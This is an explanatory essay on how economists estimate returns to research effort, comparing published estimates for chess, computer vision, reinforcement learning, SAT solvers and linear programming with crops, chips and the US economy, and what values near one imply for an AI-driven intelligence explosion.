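# Why estimated returns to research in chess, vision, SAT solving and linear programming fall near or above one

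## What the returns number measures and why one is the dividing line

Economists use the returns to research effort, usually written r, to summarise how hard progress is getting in a field. It is the number of times the field's output doubles when the research going into it doubles. Output can be almost anything that improves by degrees, such as the density of computer chips, the yield of a seed, or the amount of computation a program needs for a fixed job. Economists have computed r for whole economies and single industries, and researchers who study the pace of artificial intelligence have more recently begun to compute it for software.

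*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, estimates r for five software fields. The lowest central estimate, about 0.8, is for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The estimates for linear programming (finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints), computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, are between 1.1 and 1.6. The highest, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Estimates for the whole US economy are far lower, between 0.25 and 0.32. In theory, an r of one separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, but only under a condition that none of the five software fields currently meets.

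### Doublings of effort and doublings of output

In a field with returns of 1, each doubling of research doubles output. At returns of 2, it brings two doublings, or four times the output. At returns of 0.5, it brings half a doubling, or about 41% more output, so the field must quadruple its research to double its output. A thousandfold improvement in output is roughly ten doublings, which takes about 32 times as much research at returns of 2, a thousand times as much at returns of 1, and a million times as much at returns of 0.5.

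"Research" in this definition can mean the amount a field does each year or the running total since the field began. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the running total. The choice makes little difference when research grows at a steady exponential rate, because the yearly amount and the running total then double equally often.

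Counting output in doublings assumes that an idea is a proportional improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define ideas this way in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which prompted much of the recent work on r. Under this definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They concede that the definition is a convenient one and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

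### The Jones law of motion

The theory comes from a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. Its central equation, the Jones law of motion, ties the pace of progress to the research going in and to how far the field has already come:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of output. For software it usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much less computation (or data) a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance than at some starting date. I is research input, or whatever an analyst counts as effort, such as authors, papers, test runs or staff. Theta (θ) is a constant that sets the scale.

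Beta (β) governs how quickly further gains get harder as A rises, which economists call the fishing-out effect. If beta is 1, each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before. If beta is 2, they achieve a quarter. If beta is zero, nothing gets harder, and a fixed number of researchers can keep a field growing exponentially forever. Many growth models assume that beta is zero. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption and found that, in the US economy since the 1930s, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 while research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, had fallen by a factor of 41. They also found falling productivity in their case studies of chips, crops and medicine, as a beta above zero would produce.

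Lambda (λ) determines how much current progress speeds up when current research input rises. At a lambda of 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes." At zero, research input has no effect on progress.

The returns to research effort is the ratio of these two parameters:

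r = λ / β

Solving the equation shows why this ratio is a number of doublings. Once a field has moved well beyond its starting level, A^β is proportional to the accumulated sum of I^λ over time. If research input had been twice as high in every year, that sum would be larger by a factor of 2^λ, so A would be larger by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings. Fields with the same r can still respond differently to a change in input. A field with β and λ both at 1 and a field with both at 0.5 have returns of exactly 1, but a sudden hiring spree speeds up the first field more, and the extra speed wears off sooner.

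### Dividing one growth rate by another

Economists can often estimate r without knowing beta or lambda. The shortcut applies in balanced growth, a state in which research input and output both grow at constant exponential rates. The left side of the Jones law is then constant by definition, so the right side must be constant too. On the right side, A^(−β) shrinks at beta times the growth rate of A, and I^λ rises at lambda times the growth rate of I. The two movements have to cancel:

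λ × growth rate of I = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

This quotient is the growth-rate ratio, the simplest estimate of r. For Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, Bloom and colleagues estimate that chip density grew about 35% a year for nearly half a century while research productivity fell about 6.8% a year. Since growth held steady, research input must have risen about 6.8% a year to offset the decline, so the ratio is 35 divided by 6.8, or a little over 5. Forethought cites similar values, about 5 for AI chips and about 7 for computing hardware over a longer history, and warns that both may be somewhat too high.

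In perfect balanced growth, any pair of beta and lambda with the right quotient, r, fits the data equally well, so the data can be used to estimate r but neither parameter separately. Away from balanced growth, even r can be misleading, as it is for the chess program.

### The loop that puts the line at one

A return of 1 is a dividing line only when the output of research also does the research.

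Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article to the survey by Erdil and colleagues, sets up the simplest case. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, counted as the human-equivalent hours of research that they deliver for a given amount of computation. Let these systems do all the research on AI software, and let them run on a fixed stock of hardware, c. Research input is then c × A. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce, because the same machines can run twice as many copies. Putting c × A in place of I in the Jones law gives

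growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything except the last factor is constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ through the larger workforce and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. If λ exceeds β, so that r is above one, the growth rate rises with A. If r is below one, the growth rate falls. If r is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that the acceleration lasts only while r stays above one.

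The time that A takes to double varies inversely with its growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When lambda is 1, beta equals 1/r, and the factor becomes

2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At 0.825, the central estimate for chess, each takes 16% longer. At 1.44, roughly the estimate for computer vision, each takes 19% less time.

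Forethought uses a toy model in which AI systems write papers that make the systems more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many systems run. One system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, so it takes two months. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. The second doubling takes two systems three months to write six papers, and the third takes four systems four and a half months to write eighteen. If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. The second doubling takes a month and a half, each later one takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The dividing line is when each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of systems also doubles and each doubling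 takes the same time. The return, r, is about 0.63 in the first case, about 1.7 in the second, and one at the dividing line.

The table compares this loop with an ordinary field in which people do the research and research input doubles every ten years. Lambda is 1 throughout.

| r | Research needed for each doubling of output, relative to the previous one | Output doubling time when people do the research | Length of each doubling when the software does the research on fixed hardware |
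|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 20 years | twice the last |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 14 years | 35% longer than the last |
| 0.825 | 2.3 times | 12 years | 16% longer |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 years | the same |
| 1.44 | 1.6 times | 7 years | 19% shorter |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 5 years | 29% shorter |

A lower lambda brings every factor in the last column closer to 1 but doesn't change the dividing line. Erdil and colleagues fitted a lambda of about 0.39 for chess. At that value, a return of 0.825 makes each doubling take only 6% longer than the one before.

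Returns below one do not mean that progress stops. Forethought works through a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which adds up to a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year, with much slower progress afterwards. Returns above one, for their part, do not literally deliver infinite progress by a certain date, although the equation has that solution. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinity to the assumption that improvements feed back continuously. Real improvements arrive in rounds, because someone or something has to design, train and test each new system. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and A stays finite however fast it grows. Growth can still outrun any exponential. (Ord also uses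 the letter r, for 1 + λ − β. His r crosses one at the same point as λ/β but takes different values elsewhere, so his numbers do not compare directly with the estimates for software fields.)

### Where the line moves, and where there is none

The loop requires that a gain in A put proportionally more researchers to work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this requirement explicit by multiplying three terms: the return to research, r; the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a one percent rise in A; and the percentage rise in research effort from a one percent rise in capabilities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one. In the simple loop, the last two terms multiply to one, so r alone must exceed one. If a one percent gain in software raised research effort by only half a percent, r would have to exceed two.

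One reason to expect less than a full percent is that researchers need compute for experiments as well as for running the AI systems that generate ideas. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the condition for an explosion in three cases, which depend on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If thinking replaces experiments easily, the threshold for r stays at one. In the intermediate case, the threshold rises with the weight of compute in research, reaching 2 when that weight is one half. If thinking is a poor substitute, no value of r is enough while ideas are getting harder to find, because a fixed stock of compute caps the effective research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses separate values of r for gains in efficiency and gains in capability, and in its model an explosion requires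 the smaller of the two to exceed one.

Other feedback can lower the dividing line below one. Erdil and colleagues analyze a growth model in which capital is the research input and part of total output becomes new capital. In that model, growth becomes explosive when r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds one. If that exponent is one third, r only needs to exceed two thirds.

The type of efficiency also matters, because the loop needs software that takes less compute to run, so that the same hardware can host more researchers. Epoch AI points out that its computer vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, and its reinforcement learning estimate the amount of experience a system needs in order to learn. Neither fits the model exactly. Epoch AI also cautions that the dashed line at r = 1 on its chart of the estimates does not always have much qualitative significance.

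When people do the research, progress does not change abruptly as returns pass one. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 5% a year. With returns of 0.9, output grows by 4.5% a year and doubles about every 15 years. With returns of 1.1, it grows by 5.5% and doubles about every 13. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows in both cases. With a lambda of 1, each doubling then takes 2.2 times as long as the last when returns are 0.9, and 1.9 times as long when they are 1.1. Chip density, with returns of about 5, grew at a steady rate for decades because the number of people working on it did too. Chess programs, SAT solvers and linear programming software do not write their own successors, so a return above one in these fields means only that output has grown faster than research input.

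Even inside the loop, values just below and just above one give similar results for some time. At 0.9 each doubling of efficiency takes about 8% longer than the last, and at 1.1 it takes about 6% less time. If the first doubling took six months, the eleventh would take about thirteen months at 0.9 and a little over three at 1.1. The ten doublings before it would already have made the software about a thousand times as efficient.

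### Three ways to estimate r

Researchers have put numbers on r in three main ways, and the data available usually decide which one they can use.

The growth-rate ratio needs only the average growth rates of output and research input over the same period. Erdil and colleagues consider it suitable for rough calculations.

Maximum likelihood estimation needs a detailed record. The analyst adds random noise to the Jones law and finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The law has three unknowns (theta, beta and lambda) and even the simplest noise term adds a fourth, so a fit needs at least four observations, and a trustworthy one needs many more. Erdil and colleagues had 66 for the US economy, one for each year-to-year change between 1948 and 2014, and 255 for Stockfish.

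Bayesian updating can work with a single observation of output growth if the analyst also has a series for research input. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters, and then uses the data to revise it into a posterior. Erdil and colleagues used this method for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, where their output data was one average doubling time per field.

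## The published estimates, field by field

Chess is the only one of the five software fields with data detailed enough to fit the Jones law directly. For computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had a count of authors and one average rate of improvement per field. The chess estimate therefore deserves the most weight, and it is the only one of the five below one.

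### Chess

The Stockfish project regularly measures the strength of new versions in Elo points, a rating scale on which a fixed difference between two players corresponds to a fixed expected score. Erdil and colleagues translated the rating gains into equivalent speedups, using a conversion that a major contributor to Stockfish recommended to them. The record starts in 2013 and supplies 255 observations. (Erdil and colleagues give the period as 2013 to 2024, but they list July 2023 as the date on which they accessed the data.)

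They measured research input as the number of tests completed each day, averaged over the previous 30 days, on Fishtest, the distributed platform where Stockfish's developers test proposed changes to the program. This is an unusually direct measure of effort, since most attempts to improve Stockfish have to pass through Fishtest, but it leaves out the thinking that precedes a test.

Efficiency varies from version to version, and it jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Such a jump would be nearly impossible if the noise followed a bell curve, and a fit that assumed this would distort the other parameters to accommodate the jump. Erdil and colleagues instead used a family of distributions that allows rare, large upward jumps. They also measured time by research input, so a day of heavy testing counts as a longer period, with more expected progress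 and more random variation. They fitted the model by maximum likelihood.

The best fit has a beta of 0.476, a lambda of 0.392 and therefore an r of 0.825, with standard errors of 0.066, 0.079 and 0.15. Erdil and colleagues obtained the standard errors by refitting the model 100 times to resampled data. At the best-fit values, doubling testing raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 28% if testing stays the same. An r of one is a little more than one standard error above the estimate. Erdil and colleagues conclude that r is significantly above zero but not significantly below one.

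They also used a likelihood ratio test to check whether the amount of testing matters, comparing the best fit with lambda free to the best fit with lambda fixed at zero. The test gives p = 0.004, meaning that if testing had no effect, an improvement in fit at least this large would turn up about four times in a thousand.

The data for the whole US economy fail even this undemanding test. Erdil and colleagues ran it on the economy-wide series that Bloom and colleagues had assembled and got p = 0.13. US research input and productivity rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 annual values provide only about as much information as three independent ones for estimating beta and lambda separately. If one accepts that research drives productivity, r can be estimated quite precisely from these data, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but the data only weakly support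 that premise. Stockfish's test counts and efficiency are much less closely correlated, so the chess data can separate the two parameters.

A second check gave weaker support. Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions of the model to the first 80% of the chess observations and compared how well each predicted the remaining 20%. The version with lambda free made the later observations about 16 times as probable (2.79 natural-log units). The margin is modest and depends on where they split the data. They chose 80% so that the 2020 jump fell in the fitted part. With an earlier split, the fitted noise was almost bell-shaped in both versions, and the result depended on which version gave a jump slightly more probability.

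Causation is also a problem. Stockfish's contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case testing and progress would rise together even if extra testing did little. The usual remedy is an instrument, an outside factor that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none they trusted. They say the bias could go in either direction, and that extra controls or a different specification might plausibly overturn the finding that testing matters.

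Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in its number of tests gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.825. The ratio is higher because Stockfish was far from balanced growth, so its efficiency was growing at a temporarily fast pace. With a beta of 0.476, efficiency growth of 55% a year lowers the pace of progress by about 26% a year, while with a lambda of 0.392, 23% growth in testing raises it by only about 9%. According to the fit, then, Stockfish's progress was slowing throughout the period. If testing kept growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year (0.825 times 23%), roughly a third of the average in the record.

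Games between old and new versions offer a rough check on the 55%. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Growth of 55% a year, compounded annually, gives a 33-fold gain over eight years. If the 55% is a continuous rate, which is how Erdil and colleagues define growth rates elsewhere in their paper, the gain would be about 80-fold, much further from the measured 32.

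### Four fields with one growth rate each

In computer vision, the computation needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. In reinforcement learning, the experience a system needed halved every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred a doubling time of 2 years between 1997 and 2018 from a finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. For linear programming, they converted a ninefold speedup over 20 years into a doubling time of 6.3 years. They date the speedup to 1998 to 2018, although the paper they cite for it covers 2001 to 2020.

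They measured research input in all four fields by the number of different authors who published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, an open database that labels scholarly papers by topic. They used one label each for reinforcement learning, SAT and linear programming, but for vision they required both computer vision and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to these choices and that they had too little data to find out which was best.

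They began the Bayesian updating with a vague prior, in which r had a median of one and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 38. The model's noise is bell-shaped and has no jumps, so they could calculate the probability of a change over a decade or two in a single step from an exact formula. For the same reason, the model cannot account for a jump like the one in chess in 2020.

This procedure narrows r much more than it narrows beta or lambda. In vision, the 90% interval for lambda runs from 0.29 to 6.0, a factor of about 21, while the interval for r covers a factor of about 3. The posterior medians for lambda are above one in all four fields. The SAT median is 2.1, which, taken literally, means that doubling the number of SAT researchers would more than quadruple the pace of progress. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of studies of research in general, which found that extra effort adds less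 than proportionally to progress. The interval for lambda in SAT runs from 0.4 to 11, so the median is only weak evidence against the survey.

The table gives all five fields.

| Field | Period | Output doubles every | Research input doubles every | Growth-rate ratio | Central estimate of r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013 to 2023 or 2024 | 15 to 19 months | about 3 years | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
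| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess interval is an approximation based on the standard error and assumes a bell-shaped distribution. The range for chess output reflects the two ways of reading 55% a year. Erdil and colleagues do not list author counts for the other four fields, so each input doubling time there is the output doubling time multiplied by the growth-rate ratio.

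The intervals are narrower in fields that went through more doublings. Vision software went through about 13 in the period studied, and the top of its interval is 3 times the bottom. For SAT solvers, with about 10 doublings, the top is 5 times the bottom. The ratio is 8 for reinforcement learning, with a little over 4 doublings, and nearly 13 for linear programming, with about 3. This is expected mathematically, because after many doublings a field's starting level hardly matters and r has to be close to the growth-rate ratio. After three, the estimate depends in good part on how much research the field had absorbed before the record began, which is not in the data.

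SAT is the only field whose whole interval lies above one. For vision and reinforcement learning, the 25th percentiles are 1.24 and 1.10, so more than three quarters of the probability lies above one, though less than 95%. For linear programming, the 25th percentile is 0.68 and the median is 1.08, so the odds that the return exceeds one are close to even.

Epoch AI's companion article describes all four medians above one as not statistically significant. This does not fit the interval for SAT, whose 5th percentile is 1.28. The two might be consistent under a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, which uses the 2.5th percentile. Erdil and colleagues do not report that percentile, and it might lie below one. Epoch AI also gives Stockfish more weight than the other four estimates because its data are the best, but still considers it very plausible that returns in software exceed one.

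### How much the vision estimate depends on its doubling time

Vision has the narrowest interval of the four, but this interval treats the 9-month doubling time as exact. That estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The model attributes accuracy to computation, data and year of publication, and the improvement by year gives the rate of software progress.

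With the number of authors doubling every 13 months, a doubling time of 4 months would give a growth-rate ratio of about 3.3, and one of 25 months would give about 0.5. The uncertainty in this one input produces a range wider than the interval that Erdil and colleagues report for r.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) independently measured slower progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They held accuracy fixed at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the current interest in neural networks. The computation needed to train a system to this level fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Combined with the same author counts, this gives a ratio of about 0.8. They also measured the efficiency of running a trained classifier, which is closer to what matters for the feedback loop in software. It doubled every 13 months in one comparison and every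 15 months in another, which would give a ratio between 0.9 and 1.

These ratios are rough, because Hernandez and Brown's measurements end in 2019 and the author counts run to 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu also object to holding accuracy fixed. An easy target such as AlexNet's accuracy makes software progress look small, because early systems could have reached it with a little more computation, whereas a hard target makes almost all of the gain look like software progress. Even so, a reasonable change in how one measures vision progress moves the field's estimated return from well above one to slightly below it.

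### Go

Go has some of the fastest measured software progress of any field, but there seems to be no published fit of r for it. Erdil and colleagues did not include Go. The two main sources on Go report output but no series for research input.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero needed about 8 times less computation to reach the level its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had reached roughly a year earlier, which means efficiency doubled every 4 months. They got the factor of 8 by combining the roughly 4.4 times less computation used in AlphaZero's whole training run with the fact that it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

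At this pace, r would equal one only if research input also grew eightfold in a year. If input had only doubled, as the number of vision authors roughly did each year, r would be 3. Neither value is very informative about Go. Hernandez and Brown note that the result comes from one research group over a short period, and they place it in a different regime from their rates for image recognition and translation, where large communities worked for years. A group that has just built the first system of its kind can often build the next one with much less compute, but that is little evidence of how long such gains continue.

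*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) has a longer record of Go programs, which ends before they beat the best human players. Grace found that the programs had gained about one stone, the unit of handicap in Go, each year for three decades, with about half of the gain coming from faster hardware. Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches against strong young players, the handicap that the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and in another period it did not change for three years.

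This record allows a rough estimate of r. If hardware doubled in speed every two years and software contributed equally, Go software would have doubled in efficiency about 15 times in thirty years. A return of one would then require research input to double 15 times too, growing by a factor of about 33,000. Grace lists nine Go programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups, so the field could not have grown by anything like that factor, even if it had started with one person. A count of Go programmers would therefore put r well above one.

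The calculation has two weak points. Faster hardware brought smaller and smaller gains in playing strength as programs improved, so equal gains in stones need not mean equal multiples of computation. Go programmers also took general search and learning methods from other fields, and a narrow count omits the researchers in those fields. Grace warns that inputs are generally harder to measure than outputs. She notes that even for a chess program with a single author, it is unclear how much time the author spends on it and how many of the ideas come from the wider community.

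### The age of the estimates

All five estimates date from 2024, but the SAT and linear programming records stop in 2018, the reinforcement learning record in 2019 and the vision record in 2022. The reinforcement learning estimate covers only four years, when the field was young.

Newer work has mostly turned to software for large language models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still said that estimates of returns to AI software research are "very uncertain but straddle 1". The index page for Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the group's work up to September 2026, and none of the ten latest titles suggests a re-estimate for chess, vision, reinforcement learning, SAT or linear programming. In one of the ten, a newsletter from November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments, arguing that the existing data and assumptions are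 weaker than most people in the debate recognize. Other groups may have published newer figures for these fields, but the debate has relied on the 2024 numbers.

### Whether the estimates cluster

The central estimates range from 0.83 to 3.54, a factor of about four. Without SAT solving, the highest is 1.58, about twice the lowest. All the estimates are well above the values for the US economy and below the value for chip density. On a log scale, the SAT estimate is closer to the one for chip density than to the one for chess.

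This comparison partly mixes methods, because the figure for chips is a ratio of growth rates. That method gives about 0.27 for the US economy, between 1.45 and 4.17 for the five software fields, and about 5 for chips, so no software field is near one. Software returns seem close to one because of the fitted estimates, mainly those for chess and linear programming, where fitting lowered the number most.

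The five fields might share a single value of r, with the differences between the estimates due to error. No value lies inside all five 90% intervals, though. Values between 1.28 and 2.42 lie inside the intervals for vision, reinforcement learning, SAT and linear programming, but outside the one for chess. Values between 0.82 and 1.07 lie inside the intervals for chess, vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming, but outside the one for SAT. This is only weak evidence against a common r, and the estimates neither establish a cluster nor rule one out. With five independent 90% intervals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value even if all the models are right, and the models for four of the fields cannot be checked.

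The rate of progress varies by a factor of about eight across vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming, but the growth-rate ratio varies by only about 15%. Software efficiency doubled every 9 months in vision and every 6.3 years in linear programming. The ratios are still almost identical, 1.45 and 1.51, because the number of authors also grew faster in vision by nearly the same factor, doubling every 13 months compared with every 9.5 years. Reinforcement learning falls between the two in both efficiency growth and author growth, and its ratio is 1.66.

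SAT is the exception because its efficiency apparently doubled three times as fast as linear programming's, while its author count grew about as slowly, doubling every 8.3 years. If SAT solvers had doubled in efficiency every five and a half years instead of every two, SAT's ratio would also be 1.5. The gap between SAT and the other fields therefore depends almost entirely on the two-year doubling time, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from the pace of hardware progress.

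The Jones law predicts the agreement among vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming if these fields have the same r and have all reached balanced growth. But the same pattern could arise because fast progress attracts researchers. If authors join a field roughly in proportion to how quickly it is improving, the ratio will be similar everywhere, whatever the extra authors contribute. One average growth rate per field is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

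The match may also be partly due to which papers were counted. The author count for vision doubled every 13 months, which is about 600-fold in ten years. It probably grew this fast because it includes only papers labeled as deep learning, of which there were very few in 2012. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have started from a much larger base and grown more slowly, so the ratio for vision would be higher.

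## Explanation one: software ideas are plentiful

The simplest explanation for high returns in software is that good ideas are easier to find there than elsewhere. Forethought makes the fullest case for this, arguing that each doubling of AI software efficiency has probably taken less than twice as much research as the one before. The central estimate for computer vision, an r of 1.44, implies that each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last.

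Estimated returns to research are much lower for the US economy. Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom and colleagues estimated a beta of 3.1, assuming lambda is one. That makes r about 0.32, so each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the one before. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the data without fixing lambda, they got an r of about 0.25, which raises the factor to sixteen. The gap is large enough to need an explanation, but it may not be due to software itself.

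### Why software might have more ideas to find

The software estimates come from fields with little technical overlap, so a quirk of one method could hardly raise the returns in all of them. Forethought reports that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI suggests r is at least as high for large language models as for vision. Forethought considers the other four fields less relevant to current AI than vision.

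Forethought also argues that software improvements multiply, since a better training algorithm, a better way of adapting a trained model to its task, and a faster way of running it can all apply to the same system. It cites an analysis in which single techniques applied after training often gave efficiency gains of more than fivefold in particular domains, and occasionally about a hundredfold.

Under the Jones law, the returns to separate parts of a system can add up. Suppose efficiency is the product of two parts and researchers divide their effort between them in fixed proportions. Doubling total effort then doubles the effort on each part. If the first part doubles r₁ times and the second r₂ times, the product doubles r₁ + r₂ times. Two parts with returns of 0.7 each, below the dividing line of one, give a system with returns of 1.4. A technology with many separate places to improve can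 therefore have high returns even if progress in each place is hard. Forethought guesses that counting the parts its vision estimate leaves out might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities might plausibly do the same again. Its best guess for current AI software is an r of roughly 1 to 4, which it cuts to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

The sum raises the estimate only where the output measure leaves parts out. Stockfish's rating already captures gains from better search, better evaluation of positions and faster code, and its r is still only 0.83. The vision measure covers only training efficiency, so gains from other parts can be added. But the research input must then include the people who work on those parts. If many of them are newcomers missing from the author count, input has grown faster than estimated, and part of the upward correction disappears.

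Software ideas are also quick and cheap to test. A programmer can try a change to a chess program the same day, while a plant breeder has to wait for a harvest. But low testing costs alone do not raise r. If a test costs a tenth of what it would in another field, the same budget buys ten times as many tests every year. This raises theta, the constant in the Jones law, and leaves beta and lambda unchanged. Progress is faster, but each doubling is still harder than the last by the same factor.

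The value of r can be higher only if tests require fewer resources as the field advances. Forethought argues that this happens in AI, because more efficient training lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. If a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

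Chess lacks this feedback, because a more efficient Stockfish plays better in the same thinking time but doesn't shorten test games. Fishtest makes testing in chess about as easy as in any field, yet chess has the lowest estimate of the five. We would expect this if easy testing sped up progress without raising r, though a single field is weak evidence.

Finally, software can be copied for free. The economist Paul Romer, whose argument is retold in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, pointed out that a car company opening a second factory needs new workers and machines but can reuse its designs. Ideas in every field can be reused this way, so reuse alone cannot distinguish software from seeds. The step from idea to use does differ. Anyone can download a new version of a program as a finished product, whereas farmers have to hear about a new seed, buy it and risk a season on it. Bloom and colleagues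 measure crop progress by average yields on American farms, which also depend on weather, pests and farmers' choices, while Stockfish's record follows the newest version. A constant delay between invention and use would not change r, but a widening one would lower it in fields where output is measured by use.

### Narrow fields outside software

The five software fields are both narrower than the US economy and made up entirely of software. Bloom and colleagues studied narrow fields outside software, which lets us separate these two differences. They report a beta for each case and assume that lambda is one, so r is 1 divided by beta.

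The next table converts their figures. Its ranges also draw on *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which recalculates the betas with two other ways of turning research spending into a number of researchers, and adds cases for semiconductor productivity and for farming as a whole. Each crop's range covers a narrow count of research (seed breeding and genetic modification) and a broader one that includes crop protection. The last column gives the growth-rate ratio, calculated from the baseline growth rates, for comparison with the software ratios of 1.45 to 4.17.

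| Case | Period | r from beta | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930 to 2015 | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.36 |
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1971 to 2014 | 5 to 6 | 5.1 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry | 1975 to 2011 | about 3.3 | – |
| Farming as a whole, counting US research | 1970 to 2007 | 0.63 to 0.67 | – |
| Farming as a whole, counting worldwide research | 1980 to 2010 | 0.36 to 0.37 | – |
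| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Soybean yields | 1969 to 2009 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cotton yields | 1969 to 2009 | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.23 to about 1 |
| Wheat yields | 1969 to 2009 | 0.15 to 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.53 |
| Individual firms | three decades between 1980 and 2015 | 0.56 to 1.25 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| New drugs, cancer, heart disease | various | none | none |

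Narrowness alone does not explain high returns. Corn breeding aims to improve a single number for a single plant, which makes it narrower than computer vision, yet its returns are lower than those of the whole economy. Cotton is the only crop with a value near one, and only when the research count includes crop protection, because that count rose just 1.7-fold in forty years. By that count, cotton's research productivity improved, so its beta is negative and r cannot be estimated from it.

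Chips show that high returns are not limited to software. Transistors are physical objects, and their returns are higher than the central estimate for any of the five software fields. The result does not depend much on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures of research input, and the two least favorable count only the semiconductor research of Intel, or of Intel and AMD. Input grew by 13.6% a year on those measures, and the ratio is still about 2.6.

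Research productivity also fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, by 6.8% a year against 5.3%, even though Bloom and colleagues conclude that chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all their cases. The speed of the fall depends both on how much harder ideas get to find and on how quickly researchers advance through them. Demand for better chips grew so fast that firms kept adding researchers, who used up the easier ideas sooner.

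Returns for the firms are near one, between those for crops and chips, but they are the least reliable figures in the table. Bloom and colleagues measured a firm's ideas by growth in its sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. They kept only the decades in which a firm grew, reasoning that shrinking is clearly not a result of innovation. This makes sense for their purpose, but it raises average output growth and therefore r.

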